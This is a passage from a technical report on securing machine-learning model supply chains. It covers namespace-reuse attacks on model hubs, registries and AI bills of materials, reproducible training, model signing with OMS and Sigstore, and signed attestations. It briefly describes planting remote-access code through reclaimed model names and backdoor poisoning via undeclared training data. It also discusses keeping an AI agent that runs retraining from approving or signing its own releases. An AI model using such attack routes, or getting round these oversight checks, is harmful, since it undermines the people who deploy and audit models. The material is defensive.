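Public model names carry a similar risk. On Hugging Face, a name combines an account and a model, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register its name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, looked for models that two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, still offered after the owners' accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model with hidden code that opened a remote connection. When the service deployed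 the model under its old name, they gained access to the environment running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names an attacker could claim.

A change of owner is harder to notice than a deleted model. When a company transfers a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so users' programs keep working. If the company later deletes the old account and an attacker registers it, the redirect stops and the same programs download the attacker's model without an error. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment, but Saraf and Balassiano say anyone who downloads models by name alone is still exposed. *Pickle in the Middle*, a related report from the same research team, Unit 42, describes attacks on model uploads to Vertex AI through bucket squatting, or claiming the name of a storage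 location before its intended user does.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific commit and, for important systems, keeping a scanned copy in the company's own storage. Requesting a specific commit would protect the support assistant's engineers because an attacker's new repository wouldn't contain that commit, so the download would fail. For their own releases, the engineers can still say "production" in conversation, but the release process should look up the digest once and write it into the servers' settings, so moving the name later doesn't change what the servers load.

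### Where to store the files

Companies commonly store model versions in a registry product, in Git with an extension for large files, or in a container registry, which was designed for packaged software.

| Storage | What stays fixed | What people can change | Signature checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry product such as MLflow | The number of a version, as long as its entry exists | Aliases, labels and descriptions; authorised users can delete versions | None in MLflow's registry guide |
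| Git with Git LFS | The content behind a commit and the digest of each large file | Branches and tags; administrators can delete the files | Git can verify signed commits and tags when someone asks it to |
| Container registry | The content behind a digest | Tags such as "latest", unless the registry locks them; administrators can delete content | Usually a separate tool, run by whoever downloads the package |

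Registry products are the most convenient way to record model versions, but they offer the weakest guarantees that the records will stay intact. According to MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows*, users can modify or delete a model after logging it. Databricks' *Model Versions* explains that an administrator or the model's owner can delete a version, which also deletes its aliases. An engineer might therefore be able to hide a bad release by deleting its record.

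Anyone auditing these products could misread the word "signature". According to MLflow, every model version in Databricks' Unity Catalog must have a "model signature", but this describes the inputs and outputs the model expects. It isn't made with a private key and doesn't show who approved the version.

Git LFS replaces each large file with a small text file containing the original's SHA-256 digest, and Git stores that text file in the commit, so a signed commit indirectly covers the weights. DVC, which the engineers may already use for their data, works similarly but has traditionally used MD5. MD5 is good for finding accidental changes, but it shouldn't be the only digest in a security record because attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest.

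A container registry identifies each package by the digest of its manifest, and the software that downloads the package can check every file against the manifest. This makes it the most natural place to fetch a model by digest. But it usually doesn't record test scores or expiry dates, so many companies would keep the model's files there and its entry in a model registry product.

All three let somebody delete a version. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint government guidance, recommends archiving an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof location and storing the digests and encryption keys elsewhere. If the support assistant has 7 billion weights at two bytes each, a version takes up 14 gigabytes and a year of monthly versions takes up 168 gigabytes, which is cheap enough to store in full. A company that retrained a model of the same size every five hours would produce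 about 25 terabytes a year, and might archive only the versions it released.

### Who can train, approve and edit

Separation of duties means that no single account can both train a model version and approve it. This matters because the engineer who spent three weeks on version 18 wants it released, and an attacker who steals that engineer's password may want the same. In the support assistant's registry, the training job could add a candidate version but not edit it afterwards. A test service would add the scores, the release manager would add the approval, and the servers could only read the registry.

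In MLflow, "validation_status: approved" is a text label that an engineer attaches to a model version. It doesn't prove that the version was validated, so its reliability depends on who has permission to write it. MLflow lists role-based access control, which ties permissions to people's jobs, as a benefit of managed services such as Databricks. A company running the open-source version should find out who can edit the registry before relying on its labels.

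Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* gives the example of letting data scientists read production models but not change them. Snowflake, another data-platform company, lets customers grant ownership, usage or read permission on a model. The owner can manage versions and update the model's records, so a training job that owns the production model could change the records of versions it produced. A company can avoid this by keeping candidates and approved versions under separate owners. The training job owns the candidates, and a release service copies a version across only after approval, checking that the digest hasn't changed.

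An AI agent that runs the retraining needs the same limits. It often uses the account of the engineer who started it, so if that engineer can approve releases, the agent can too. Giving the agent its own account with permission only to train prevents this. A second agent can help review the result, but it should read the test scores from the test service, not from the first agent's summary. If both agents share an account, the registry can't show that one trained the model and the other reviewed it.

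A small team can have its two engineers approve each other's versions. The registry's administrator can usually still edit everything, but sending a copy of each entry to storage that the administrator can't alter makes later changes visible.

Another weakness is that the training team often supplies the record itself. *AIBoMGen* (2026) points out that most mainstream training platforms rely entirely on trust in the developer and produce no cryptographic evidence of what happened during training. In its proposed system, the platform generates and signs the record while the job runs, so no one has to trust the developer to write it correctly.

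### AI bills of materials

A registry entry is for the company's own use, whereas an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists a system's models, datasets and software in a format that other organisations' programs can read. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets a company check whether any of them has a newly discovered flaw. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to require and maintain AIBOMs or equivalent documents.

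The two main AIBOM formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, and both can describe training data. In a CycloneDX example, the entry for a text-to-speech model lists version 0.9.0 of another model as its ancestor and refers to a separate entry for the training dataset. SPDX can record a dataset's origin, quality and licence, and how its creators collected and processed it. SPDX's *Dataset* profile requires each dataset to link to both the licence its publisher declares and the licence the AIBOM's author concludes applies.

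The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) went further in May, when it published a list of recommended fields. For each dataset, the list includes a digest, its origin, any processing and labelling, its statistical properties and whether it contains sensitive data. For each model, it includes a digest, the training methods and the earlier model it came from. The list is called "minimum elements" but is voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson object in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) that an optional list can't serve as a minimum, and that fields such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

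They propose starting with basic facts such as names, versions, suppliers, licences and digests. They consider a dataset's original sources and processing history valuable but hard to standardise. The engineers already have much of this history for the support assistant's own data, from the signed revisions they made at intake, but they lack it for the base model because many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson recommend recording such gaps explicitly as "known unknowns", as the last row in version 18's entry does. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the supplier refused to answer or nobody asked.

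Public documentation often lacks the information needed to complete an AIBOM. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and none scored above 68.7. The average overstates how much information the files contained, because every file received 20 points for having the format's required structure. Only 39% listed any dataset, 25% included training settings, and 17% described technical limitations. Almost all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

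Seven fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in every file. The tool probably caused some of these gaps, since many model pages on Hugging Face do describe intended uses. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected their results. The study also measures what a program could gather from public pages, not the quality of AIBOMs that developers wrote themselves.

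Every retrained version needs a new AIBOM. Generating it from the registry entry at least ensures that the digests are right, whereas someone who updates a document by hand each month may well release version 18 with version 17's list of data.

### Why the same record can produce different weights

The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components with instructions, and users build the model themselves and compare its digest with the developer's. This works for much ordinary software, but with a trained model the digests will often differ even if everyone has been honest.

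The main cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first sum, each 0.4 is too small to change the rounded total. In the second, the two 0.4s are added first to make 0.8, which is enough to round the total up. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. A GPU, the type of chip that does most training, divides long sums among thousands of parallel units. In some operations it adds their results in the order they arrive, which can change from run to run.

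Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny difference can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites earlier research in which changing a single bit in the initial weights led to a very different final model.

Recording the random seed helps engineers reproduce a training run, but it isn't always enough. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate different random numbers from the same seed. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the order in which the model sees its training data. *Hawkeye* (2026) distinguishes differences caused by software, which engineers can remove by fixing the order of operations, from those caused by the chips, which are harder to reproduce on other hardware.

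Most training software has a deterministic mode that removes much of the variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises the advice from PyTorch, a widely used training framework, that the right settings can make a run repeatable on one platform and software release but don't generally guarantee exact results on different hardware or versions. Determinism also slows computation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that fixing the order of operations slowed matrix multiplication by about 20% in one project to make language models answer consistently. It also describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end, so exact repeatability is possible even at that scale.

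Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.61 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any training step exactly on a single machine, even with a different type of chip. They fixed the order of every sum, used one random number generator on all hardware, and made the order of the data independent of the number of machines. They published the data, the code and a copy of the model's state every 100 steps. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take too long, so they ask many volunteers to check different steps, and some steps may go unchecked. An exact match shows only that the developers used the data they declared, which could still be poisoned.

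Without such a system, the record of version 18 is still useful. The digest of its weights identifies the approved files even if nobody can reproduce them. If the engineers retrain from the recorded inputs and get the same digest, they have strong evidence that those inputs produced version 18. If they get a different digest, they can conclude little unless they already know that their setup gives repeatable results. They can check this by running the first 100 steps twice on the same machines and comparing the weights.

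They can also compare behaviour. Suppose three new runs from the same record score 91.1%, 91.3% and 91.6% on the test questions. Version 18's 91.4% falls within that range, while a score of 84% would suggest that the record is wrong or incomplete. But similar scores can't rule out 250 extra conversations that planted a backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues make the same objection to approximate methods of verifying a training run.

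The engineers can't count on being able to recreate a lost file from its record. If someone deletes version 18's weights, retraining from the record will probably produce a slightly different model, which needs its own entry, tests and approval.

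## Signing the model files

The registry entry for version 18 contains digests of its files, but anyone who can edit both the registry and the storage could replace a file and its digest together. A digital signature makes this harder because the attacker also needs a private key.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format that covers all of a model's files with one signature. Google (2023) argued that signing would discourage the owners of model hubs, the sites that distribute models, from swapping one model for another. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release of the signing software on 4 April 2025. That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format as a standard that other programs can adopt.

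### From four files to one signature

Suppose version 18 consists of two 7 GB weight files, a tokenizer and a configuration file with settings such as the maximum conversation length. The signing program first calculates a digest of each file, usually with SHA-256. It can also divide a large file into parts and calculate a digest of each, so several processors can share the work.

The program then writes a manifest listing each file's path and digest in a canonical form, which has fixed rules for details such as file order and spacing. Without these rules, two programs could write different text for the same files, and a signature on one version wouldn't be valid for the other. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) suggests also calculating a root digest at this point, so that other records can refer to the whole model by a single value.

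Next, the program writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in an envelope. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that this avoids separate files for the manifest and its signature. The program then puts the envelope in a bundle with whatever a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. It saves the bundle as a small file, called model.sig by default, which the engineers store beside the model. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so the method works with any file format.

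The software skips Git's own files by default, and engineers can tell it to skip others. A skipped file has no protection, so they should make sure the server never reads one.

To verify the model, a user runs a program that checks the signature and the signer's identity, extracts the manifest, calculates fresh digests of the files and compares them with the digests in the manifest. The user has to specify whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software's documentation, explains that verification has no sensible default signer.

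If someone edits the configuration file after signing and lowers the maximum conversation length from 32,000 tokens to 500, the assistant can no longer use what customers wrote a few messages earlier.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the file on the server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight file | 4be1093d | 4be1093d | Match |
| Second weight file | c07f5a62 | c07f5a62 | Match |
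| Tokenizer | 91d407bb | 91d407bb | Match |
| Configuration | 2e90b6d4 | f318ac07 | No match |

The signature is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed, but verification fails at the fourth comparison, and one mismatch is enough to reject the whole model. If the attacker also writes the new digest, f318ac07, into the manifest, all four digests match but the signature no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker then signs the new manifest with another key, the signature is valid, and only checking the signer's identity can catch the change. A user who accepts a valid signature from anyone would load the altered model.

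Red Hat ran a similar test on a model from IBM. After someone deleted the configuration file, the program reported a "signature mismatch", although the signature was intact and the list of files had changed. An engineer who sees this message should compare the files one by one before suspecting a stolen key.

### Why separate signatures are weaker

The engineers could instead sign each of the four files separately. Each signature would show that its file was genuine, but not that the four files belonged together. Someone could put version 17's tokenizer beside version 18's weights, and every signature would pass even if the two didn't work together. Someone could also delete a file along with its signature, and the remaining files would still pass.

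Signing a single archive of all the files would prevent such mixing, but the engineers would have to hash and distribute all 14 GB again after changing one line of the configuration, and nobody could check one file without the whole archive. With a manifest, the engineers calculate one new digest and sign a short list.

Another benefit, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, is that when a hub offers a model in several file formats, a user who needs only one can check just that format's files. But a program that accepts a partial copy can't also treat every missing file as an error. For the support assistant, the server should require all four files.

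### Four ways to hold the signing key

A signature can be trusted only as far as access to the private key is controlled. OMS lets engineers sign with a plain key, a key with a certificate from their own organisation, a key inside a hardware device, or a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software.

| Method | What a thief needs | How misuse shows |
|---|---|---|
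| Long-lived key in a file | A copy of the file, and its password if it has one | Someone finds a signed model that the company never released |
| Organisation's certificates | A copy of a certified key, or control of the system that issues certificates | The issuing records show unexpected certificates, but not what a stolen key signed |
| Hardware module | Permission to send it signing requests | The device's log shows extra requests, if it keeps one and someone reads it |
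| Sigstore | Control of the login or the automated job while signing | The transparency log shows an unexpected entry under the company's identity |

A long-lived key is the easiest to set up, since two commands create one, but its theft is also the most likely to go unnoticed. If someone copies the key from a laptop backup, the company sees nothing wrong because it still has its own copy. The thief can then sign models until every server stops trusting that key.

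The company can run or hire a certificate authority, which issues a certificate, a signed document confirming that a key belongs to the release team. Servers trust the authority, so the engineers can replace the team's key every year without reconfiguring each server. A stolen key still works until the company withdraws its certificate or the certificate expires.

NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue with its own key and publishes the matching certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the model, signature and certificate from NGC. Someone who took over the catalogue might be able to replace all three, so a careful user would confirm the certificate by another route, just as they would a published digest, and then keep it.

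A hardware module signs models on request and is designed never to release the key. An attacker who breaks into the release server can use the module but can't copy the key, so they can no longer sign models once the company shuts them out. Models they have already signed still have valid signatures. The OMS software supports these modules if the key uses one of three standard elliptic curves. It can read the module's PIN from a file, which suits overnight jobs but exposes the PIN to anyone who can read the file.

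Sigstore removes the need to store a signing key. The job creates a new pair of keys and proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority through a login provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The authority then issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The job signs the manifest, records the event in a transparency log, and can then delete the private key so that nobody can steal it later.

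The log is append-only, and its entries form a tree of digests like the one for the June batch. The job stores the signature together with a proof that its entry is in the log. In a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 digests, since 2³⁰ is a little over a billion. Users can also verify version 18 long after the signing certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the job signed it while the certificate was valid.

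Sigstore presents the log as protection against a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name. The log makes the signing visible to anyone who checks, but it doesn't prevent it, and the insider's model will pass verification. The company therefore has to monitor the log. If the support assistant's team signs twice a month, a third entry should prompt a phone call. A team that releases every five hours, or nearly 150 times a month, would need a program to compare the log with the registry.

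Competitors can also see from public log entries how often the company signs a model and under which identity. A company can avoid this by running a private copy of Sigstore, but its own administrators then control the log meant to expose insiders. Regularly sending copies of the log to an outside party would restore some of the protection.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends the OMS format with any of these methods. It describes short-lived certificates as an emerging standard because long-lived keys can leak. It cites SolarWinds as an example of a leak, but short-lived certificates wouldn't have helped there because SolarWinds itself signed the malicious code.

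### Which identity should sign an automated run

When a person signs through Sigstore, the certificate contains an email address. IBM signs its Granite models this way and tells users to check for Granite.Preview@ibm.com. A match shows that someone with access to that account signed the model, but not which person or program did.

An automated job can have its own identity. Sigstore accepts jobs from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and Buildkite, whose identities include different amounts of detail. GitHub's includes the code repository, the file that defines the job and the branch it came from. The support assistant's servers could therefore accept only models signed by the job defined in the file "retrain" on the main branch, and reject one from an engineer's experimental branch. Google Cloud's identity includes only an account and a project, so any program that runs under that account can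 sign with the same identity. On Google Cloud, the engineers should create an account used only for signing.

These details matter more when an AI agent runs the retraining. As with the registry, the agent shouldn't use a person's account. If it signs through the release manager's login, the log will show a human approval that never happened. The agent should instead start a job that signs with its own identity, so the signature shows that the job produced the files.

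The agent must not be able to edit that job, because if it can change the job's definition on the main branch, it can sign any file under the expected identity. The same applies to the training code the job runs, so a person should review the agent's changes before they reach the main branch. The release manager can add a second signature after approval, using a login that the agent can't access.

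Some hubs are adding accounts for automated work. Hugging Face (2026) announced service accounts for its enterprise customers in June. These accounts make it easier to revoke a program's access without locking out an engineer.

### Signing after training and again at publication

Suppose version 18 finishes training on 3 July and the release manager approves it on 9 July. The weights sit in storage for those six days while people test them. If the company doesn't sign the weights until 9 July, an insider can replace them after the last test, and the release team will sign the replacement.

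The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. The training job signs the files on 3 July. On 9 July, the release service checks that signature, confirms that the digests match the ones the testers used, and only then adds its own signature. If someone swaps the files on 8 July, these checks now find a mismatch before release.

The training signature alone isn't enough either, because the training job signs every model it finishes, including those that fail their tests. Servers should therefore require the release signature, and the company should check the training signature before it releases a model.

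The files often change legitimately between training and release. Engineers may compress the weights from two bytes per number to one, which changes every digest, so the release service can't directly compare the new digests with those from training. The compression job therefore has to verify the training signature on its input and sign its output. Otherwise, an insider could swap the model during compression.

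NVIDIA signs its model files after training, optimisation and packaging, just before publishing them. Customers can use the signature to confirm that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, but not to detect whether files were swapped during packaging. NVIDIA may check for swaps internally, but customers can't tell from the signature.

Signing at the end of training leaves the training unprotected. If an attacker controls the machine that runs the job, the job will sign the attacker's weights. Developers also forget manual steps. Google (2025) hopes that training frameworks will eventually sign and verify models automatically, without any change to the developer's code.

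### The cost of hashing a large model

Signing a short manifest takes milliseconds, whatever the size of the model. Almost all the work goes into calculating the digests, because the program has to read every byte. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each,

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

140 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 70 seconds

Hashing the 14 GB support assistant would take seven seconds, and hashing a 140 GB model would take over a minute. Either delay is trivial once a month, and even a team that releases every five hours would spend only 0.4% of its time hashing the larger model. The delay matters more on the servers. If a company starts 200 servers during a busy afternoon to run the larger model, each one spends over a minute verifying the files before it can answer requests.

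A modern processor with built-in instructions for SHA-256 can realistically hash 2 GB per second, but other hash functions can be much slower. *Sentry* reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds depending on the function. The model occupied about 8.6 GB, so the slowest function processed roughly 0.33 GB per second. At that rate, hashing 140 GB would take about seven minutes.

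Sentry speeds this up by hashing the weights in the memory of the GPU that will run the model. An ordinary hash function runs poorly on a GPU because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.

The researchers ran the same work for five models on a workstation GPU and an ordinary processor. Their fastest GPU version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the processor. The highest figure was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, which the processor handled slowly. With SHA-256, the gain on the same GPU was at most 30-fold, because the processor has special instructions that made it faster. A data-centre GPU reached 52-fold.

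GPUs often store a model's layers, the stages through which it processes input, in scattered places in memory. Copying the layers into one continuous area before hashing takes as much extra memory as the model itself. Sentry's fastest version hashes each layer in place and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. Another version also records a digest for each layer, which is slower but shows which layers changed.

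The largest model in these tests was about a fortieth of the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. A model that large takes up 140 GB and doesn't fit in the test GPU's 48 GB of memory, so the results don't show how well the method works when a model is split across several GPUs. Faster hashing also can't shorten the time needed to read the model from disk, which would be 28 seconds for 140 GB at 5 GB per second.

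Sentry hashes a file as a tree of blocks, so its digests differ from those in a standard OMS signature, which hashes the file in one pass. The company would have to use the same method to sign and verify. Sentry also hashes only what the GPU loads, so the tokenizer and configuration still need an ordinary check.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, an Intel Labs paper from the same month, describes a similar design for Intel's GPUs. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the program loads it in pieces, keeps the digest of each piece and builds the tree at the end. The program can also divide the work among several GPUs.

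According to the paper, signing a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU, but its other figures suggest a smaller gain from using the GPU. It estimates that a processor would need 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. At those speeds, a processor would take 36 to 72 seconds for 100 GB. The GPU would need at least three seconds just to receive that much data at the paper's stated connection speed of 32 GB per second.

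### Hashing only what changed

Both designs can avoid repeating work when part of a model stays the same. A tree with 8,192-byte blocks divides a 140 GB model into about 17 million blocks. If one block changes, the program rehashes that block and one node at each of the 25 levels above it, and reuses the other hashes.

The time this saves depends on how the model is retrained. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight slightly, so nearly every block needs a new digest. If engineers train only the last eight of a model's 80 equal-sized layers, they need to hash 14 GB instead of 140 GB, which takes seven seconds instead of 70. If they train an adapter and leave the base model unchanged, they can hash just the small adapter file and reuse the base model's digests. The new manifest should list both sets of digests, so that nobody can combine the adapter with a different base model.

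Reusing a digest is safe only if the file hasn't changed since the digest was computed. If someone tampers with a frozen layer and the engineers reuse its old digest, they will sign a manifest that doesn't match the files. The server will catch the mismatch if it runs a full check, but not if it also reuses old results.

For datasets, Sentry uses lattice hashing, which adds the digests of the records together instead of arranging them in a tree. To replace one record, the program subtracts its old digest and adds the new one:

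new total = old total − H(old record) + H(new record), modulo q

Modulo q means keeping only the remainder after division by q. With q = 100 and digests of 41, 77 and 90, the total is 208, which leaves 8. If the second record changes and its digest becomes 15, the new total is 8 − 77 + 15 = −54, and adding 100 gives a remainder of 46. Adding 41, 15 and 90 from scratch gives 146, which also leaves 46.

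The digests can be added in any order, so a training job can read the records in random order and still get the signed total. It can also keep a separate total for each supplier. Sentry authenticated datasets up to 180 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Unlike a Merkle tree, a sum lets an attacker who controls many records search for a different combination with the same total. Long digests make that search impractical, but Sentry's are only 64 bytes, so a Merkle tree is safer for data from strangers.

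### Signatures that withstand quantum computers

Sigstore and most OMS users rely on elliptic-curve signatures. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the private key for these signatures from the public key, which would let an attacker sign a model in the company's name without stealing anything. Signatures are safe from this attack until such a computer exists, whereas an attacker can collect encrypted messages today and read them later (Sigstore, 2025).

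The support assistant's models stay in service for a month or two, so the problem is less pressing than for software in a car or a power station, but deadlines may still force a change. NIST published two quantum-resistant signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. Its draft plan would discourage today's algorithms from 2030 and forbid them from 2035. A separate US policy for national security systems requires quantum-resistant algorithms in new products from January 2027. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, aims to switch by 2029 and considers ML-DSA the best all-round choice so far, despite the size of its signatures.

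According to *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026), a common elliptic-curve signature takes up about 72 bytes, while signatures from two versions of ML-DSA take up 3,309 and 4,627 bytes. The difference is negligible beside a 14 GB model, but the ML-DSA signatures are a problem for Sigstore's log and certificates, which store signatures for very large numbers of small files.

Conner compares three changes to Sigstore. The log could add a quantum-resistant signature to its entries, which would expose a forged certificate but not prevent one. The authority could add a second signature to every certificate. Older programs would ignore it, but the bundle beside each model would grow from 6.5 KB to 43.6 KB. Or the authority could collect up to 295 certificates in a Merkle tree and sign them together. That keeps the bundle to 15.1 KB, but signers have to wait for a batch to fill, and every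 program that verifies signatures needs an update. None of these changes protects the signature on the model, which depends on the signer's own key. In May 2026, the choice among the three was still open. Transparency.dev Summit's *Simplicity through Transparency* describes a design that would use the change to simplify Sigstore around its log.

The OMS format doesn't depend on one algorithm, but the software is less flexible. The software's instructions for version 1.1.1, from October 2025, cover elliptic-curve keys but not ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant algorithm. Sigstore added ML-DSA to its specification in 2025 so that developers could experiment, but is waiting for well-tested software libraries before supporting it in its public service. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) reports that companies running their own Sigstore can now choose which algorithms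 to accept. Trail of Bits also wrote working versions of ML-DSA and LMS, an older quantum-resistant method, as a demonstration.

Supporting more than one signature algorithm creates a risk. Trail of Bits cites a flaw in some login-token software, which accepted unsigned tokens if they specified the algorithm "none". Sigstore therefore takes the algorithm from the verifier's settings, not from the signed file, and allows only fixed pairs of signature algorithm and hash function. In one test, a log configured for two algorithms rejected an entry that used a third.

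The support assistant's engineers can sign now and add a second, quantum-resistant signature later without changing the model, because the signature is a separate file. For archived versions, they should add the second signature while the old ones are still trustworthy, after checking the files against the old manifest.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in NGC in March 2025, a month before version 1.0 of the software, and calls itself the first major hub to do so. Its statements about how many of them it signs have varied. A July 2025 announcement referred to all NVIDIA-published models, while an NVIDIA white paper described signing all of them as an eventual goal. The current documentation, *Model Signature Verification*, again says that NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in NGC.

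One of the signed models is a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A customer who verifies it learns that NVIDIA published those files. To confirm that they match what Meta trained, the customer would need a signature from Meta or would have to trust that NVIDIA checked.

There is less evidence about the big open hubs. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote that Kaggle and Hugging Face did not show whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained. OpenSSF has since described a prototype for Kaggle in which the hub signs each model at upload, under the uploader's account, and displays the result. This would spread signing quickly because developers wouldn't have to do anything, but anyone who uploaded with a stolen account or a leaked access token would also get a valid signature.

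In late 2026, someone downloading a model from either hub should therefore look for a signature file and verify it themselves, as IBM's instructions for Granite describe. Many models won't have a signature file, but the company can still record the digests on first download and sign its own copy, which protects the files from then on.

Signing is further along for ordinary software than for models. Sigstore lists three large software repositories, including PyPI, that adopted its signed statements between May 2024 and January 2025. The OMS software is distributed on PyPI, where its October 2025 release was still labeled "alpha". NVIDIA recommends checking the digest of the OMS download too, because a tampered verification program could approve any model.

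## Proving how a version was made

To show which conversations version 18 learned from and which script ran, the training job has to sign an attestation, a statement about how it made the files. The signature on the version itself doesn't include this information.

### Three kinds of signed claim

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of claim about a model. Integrity claims give the model's digest, provenance claims name the process and inputs that produced it, and property claims cover anything else, such as a test score. For version 18, the training job could sign an integrity claim that the files have the digest 7c1fe20a and a provenance claim that the job made them from version 17 and the June batch. The test service could sign a property claim that the model answered 91.4% of 2,000 questions correctly. Every claim includes the words "as attested by identity A", because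 its value depends on who made it.

The Coalition also describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, a company signs its model files and treats the model as a sealed package, as the support assistant's engineers already do. At level 2, it links signatures so that each version can be traced back to the models and data it came from. At level 3, it writes attestations in a fixed structure that programs can read and enforces rules automatically, for example by refusing to deploy a model trained on an unapproved dataset. A company at level 3 will often receive models from suppliers at level 1, so it needs a rule for incomplete records.

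### An attestation for version 18

To reach level 2, the training job could sign a statement like this one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 18, manifest digest 7c1fe20a |
| Previous version | Version 17, manifest digest 3ab05d6e |
| Attestation for version 17 | a6f30e92 |
| New data | June batch with corrected distances, root digest 5f6e91c3 |
| Attestation for the June batch | 88b2d14f |
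| Older data for replay | Root digests of two earlier batches |
| Code and settings | Commit b20d7713, configuration d94a1c08 |
| Training job | "retrain" on the main branch, finished 3 July |
| Signer | The identity of that job |

Most of this is also in the registry. The important additions are the digests of earlier attestations, which *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses to link the stages of a model's history.

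Suppose someone changes the batch named in version 17's attestation to hide that the version was trained on a bad one. The rewritten attestation has the digest 31c9f7d0, but version 18's attestation still contains the original digest, a6f30e92. To hide the change, the forger would also have to rewrite and sign the attestations of version 18 and every later version. An auditor can follow the links from version 18 back to version 1 and the base model. The chain ends there because the base model's developer supplies no attestation.

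### Borrowing from ordinary software

Software engineers already have two frameworks for such records. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for describing how a program was built and from what. The system that builds the program signs the description. in-toto lets a company check that the expected parties carried out a whole sequence of steps in the expected order. For the support assistant, an in-toto policy could require the export service to produce the batch, the retrain job to train on it and the test service to test the result, so an untested version would fail the check.

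In 2023, Google compared training to building software and proposed applying SLSA to models without extending it. But the ready-made platforms it recommended were for training without GPUs or Google's own AI chips, which excludes most language models. Google also said SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. By early 2025, according to Spoczynski and colleagues, some developers had begun using SLSA for fine-tuning.

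The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing a model's components with in-toto doesn't scale to large models, although the OMS signature uses in-toto's statement format. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* points out that models also change after they are built, because a running server may combine a base model, adapters and prompt templates. An attestation for each part doesn't show which combination produced a customer's answer. An auditor also can't rely on rebuilding a model to check its attestation, because runs can differ even when nobody has tampered with them.

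### When the claim is false

The main objection to attestations is that a signed claim can be false. An engineer could add 250 fake conversations during training and sign a statement that names only the June batch. The signature would be valid and every digest in the statement would be correct.

The Coalition answers that the claim has a named author. Readers decide whom to trust before they check a signature, and if a claim turns out to be false, they can stop trusting whoever made it. This works reasonably well for a contractor who fine-tunes models for several clients. If the contractor signs a statement that the training used only licensed data, and a client later finds otherwise, the contractor can't easily deny making the claim and may lose the other clients.

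The threat of losing trust deters false statements only if someone would discover them, and a backdoor may go unnoticed for years or never be found.

A signed statement is even weaker evidence of how a version was made when an attacker has taken over the training system. The training job then signs the attacker's statement under its real identity, and the company takes the blame for a claim it didn't knowingly make. If the company stops trusting the job's signatures, it also has to reject the good versions the job signed, at least until its engineers work out when the attack began.

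With Sigstore, an attacker who controls a training job can get a signing certificate in the job's name. The Coalition argues that attackers would have to compromise several parties to hide their involvement, such as both the training system and the system that issues certificates, but this case shows that they don't always have to. If the training platform writes the attestation where the training script can't reach it, a dishonest engineer can't falsify it, but someone who controls the platform still can.

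### Why undeclared data is harder to rule out

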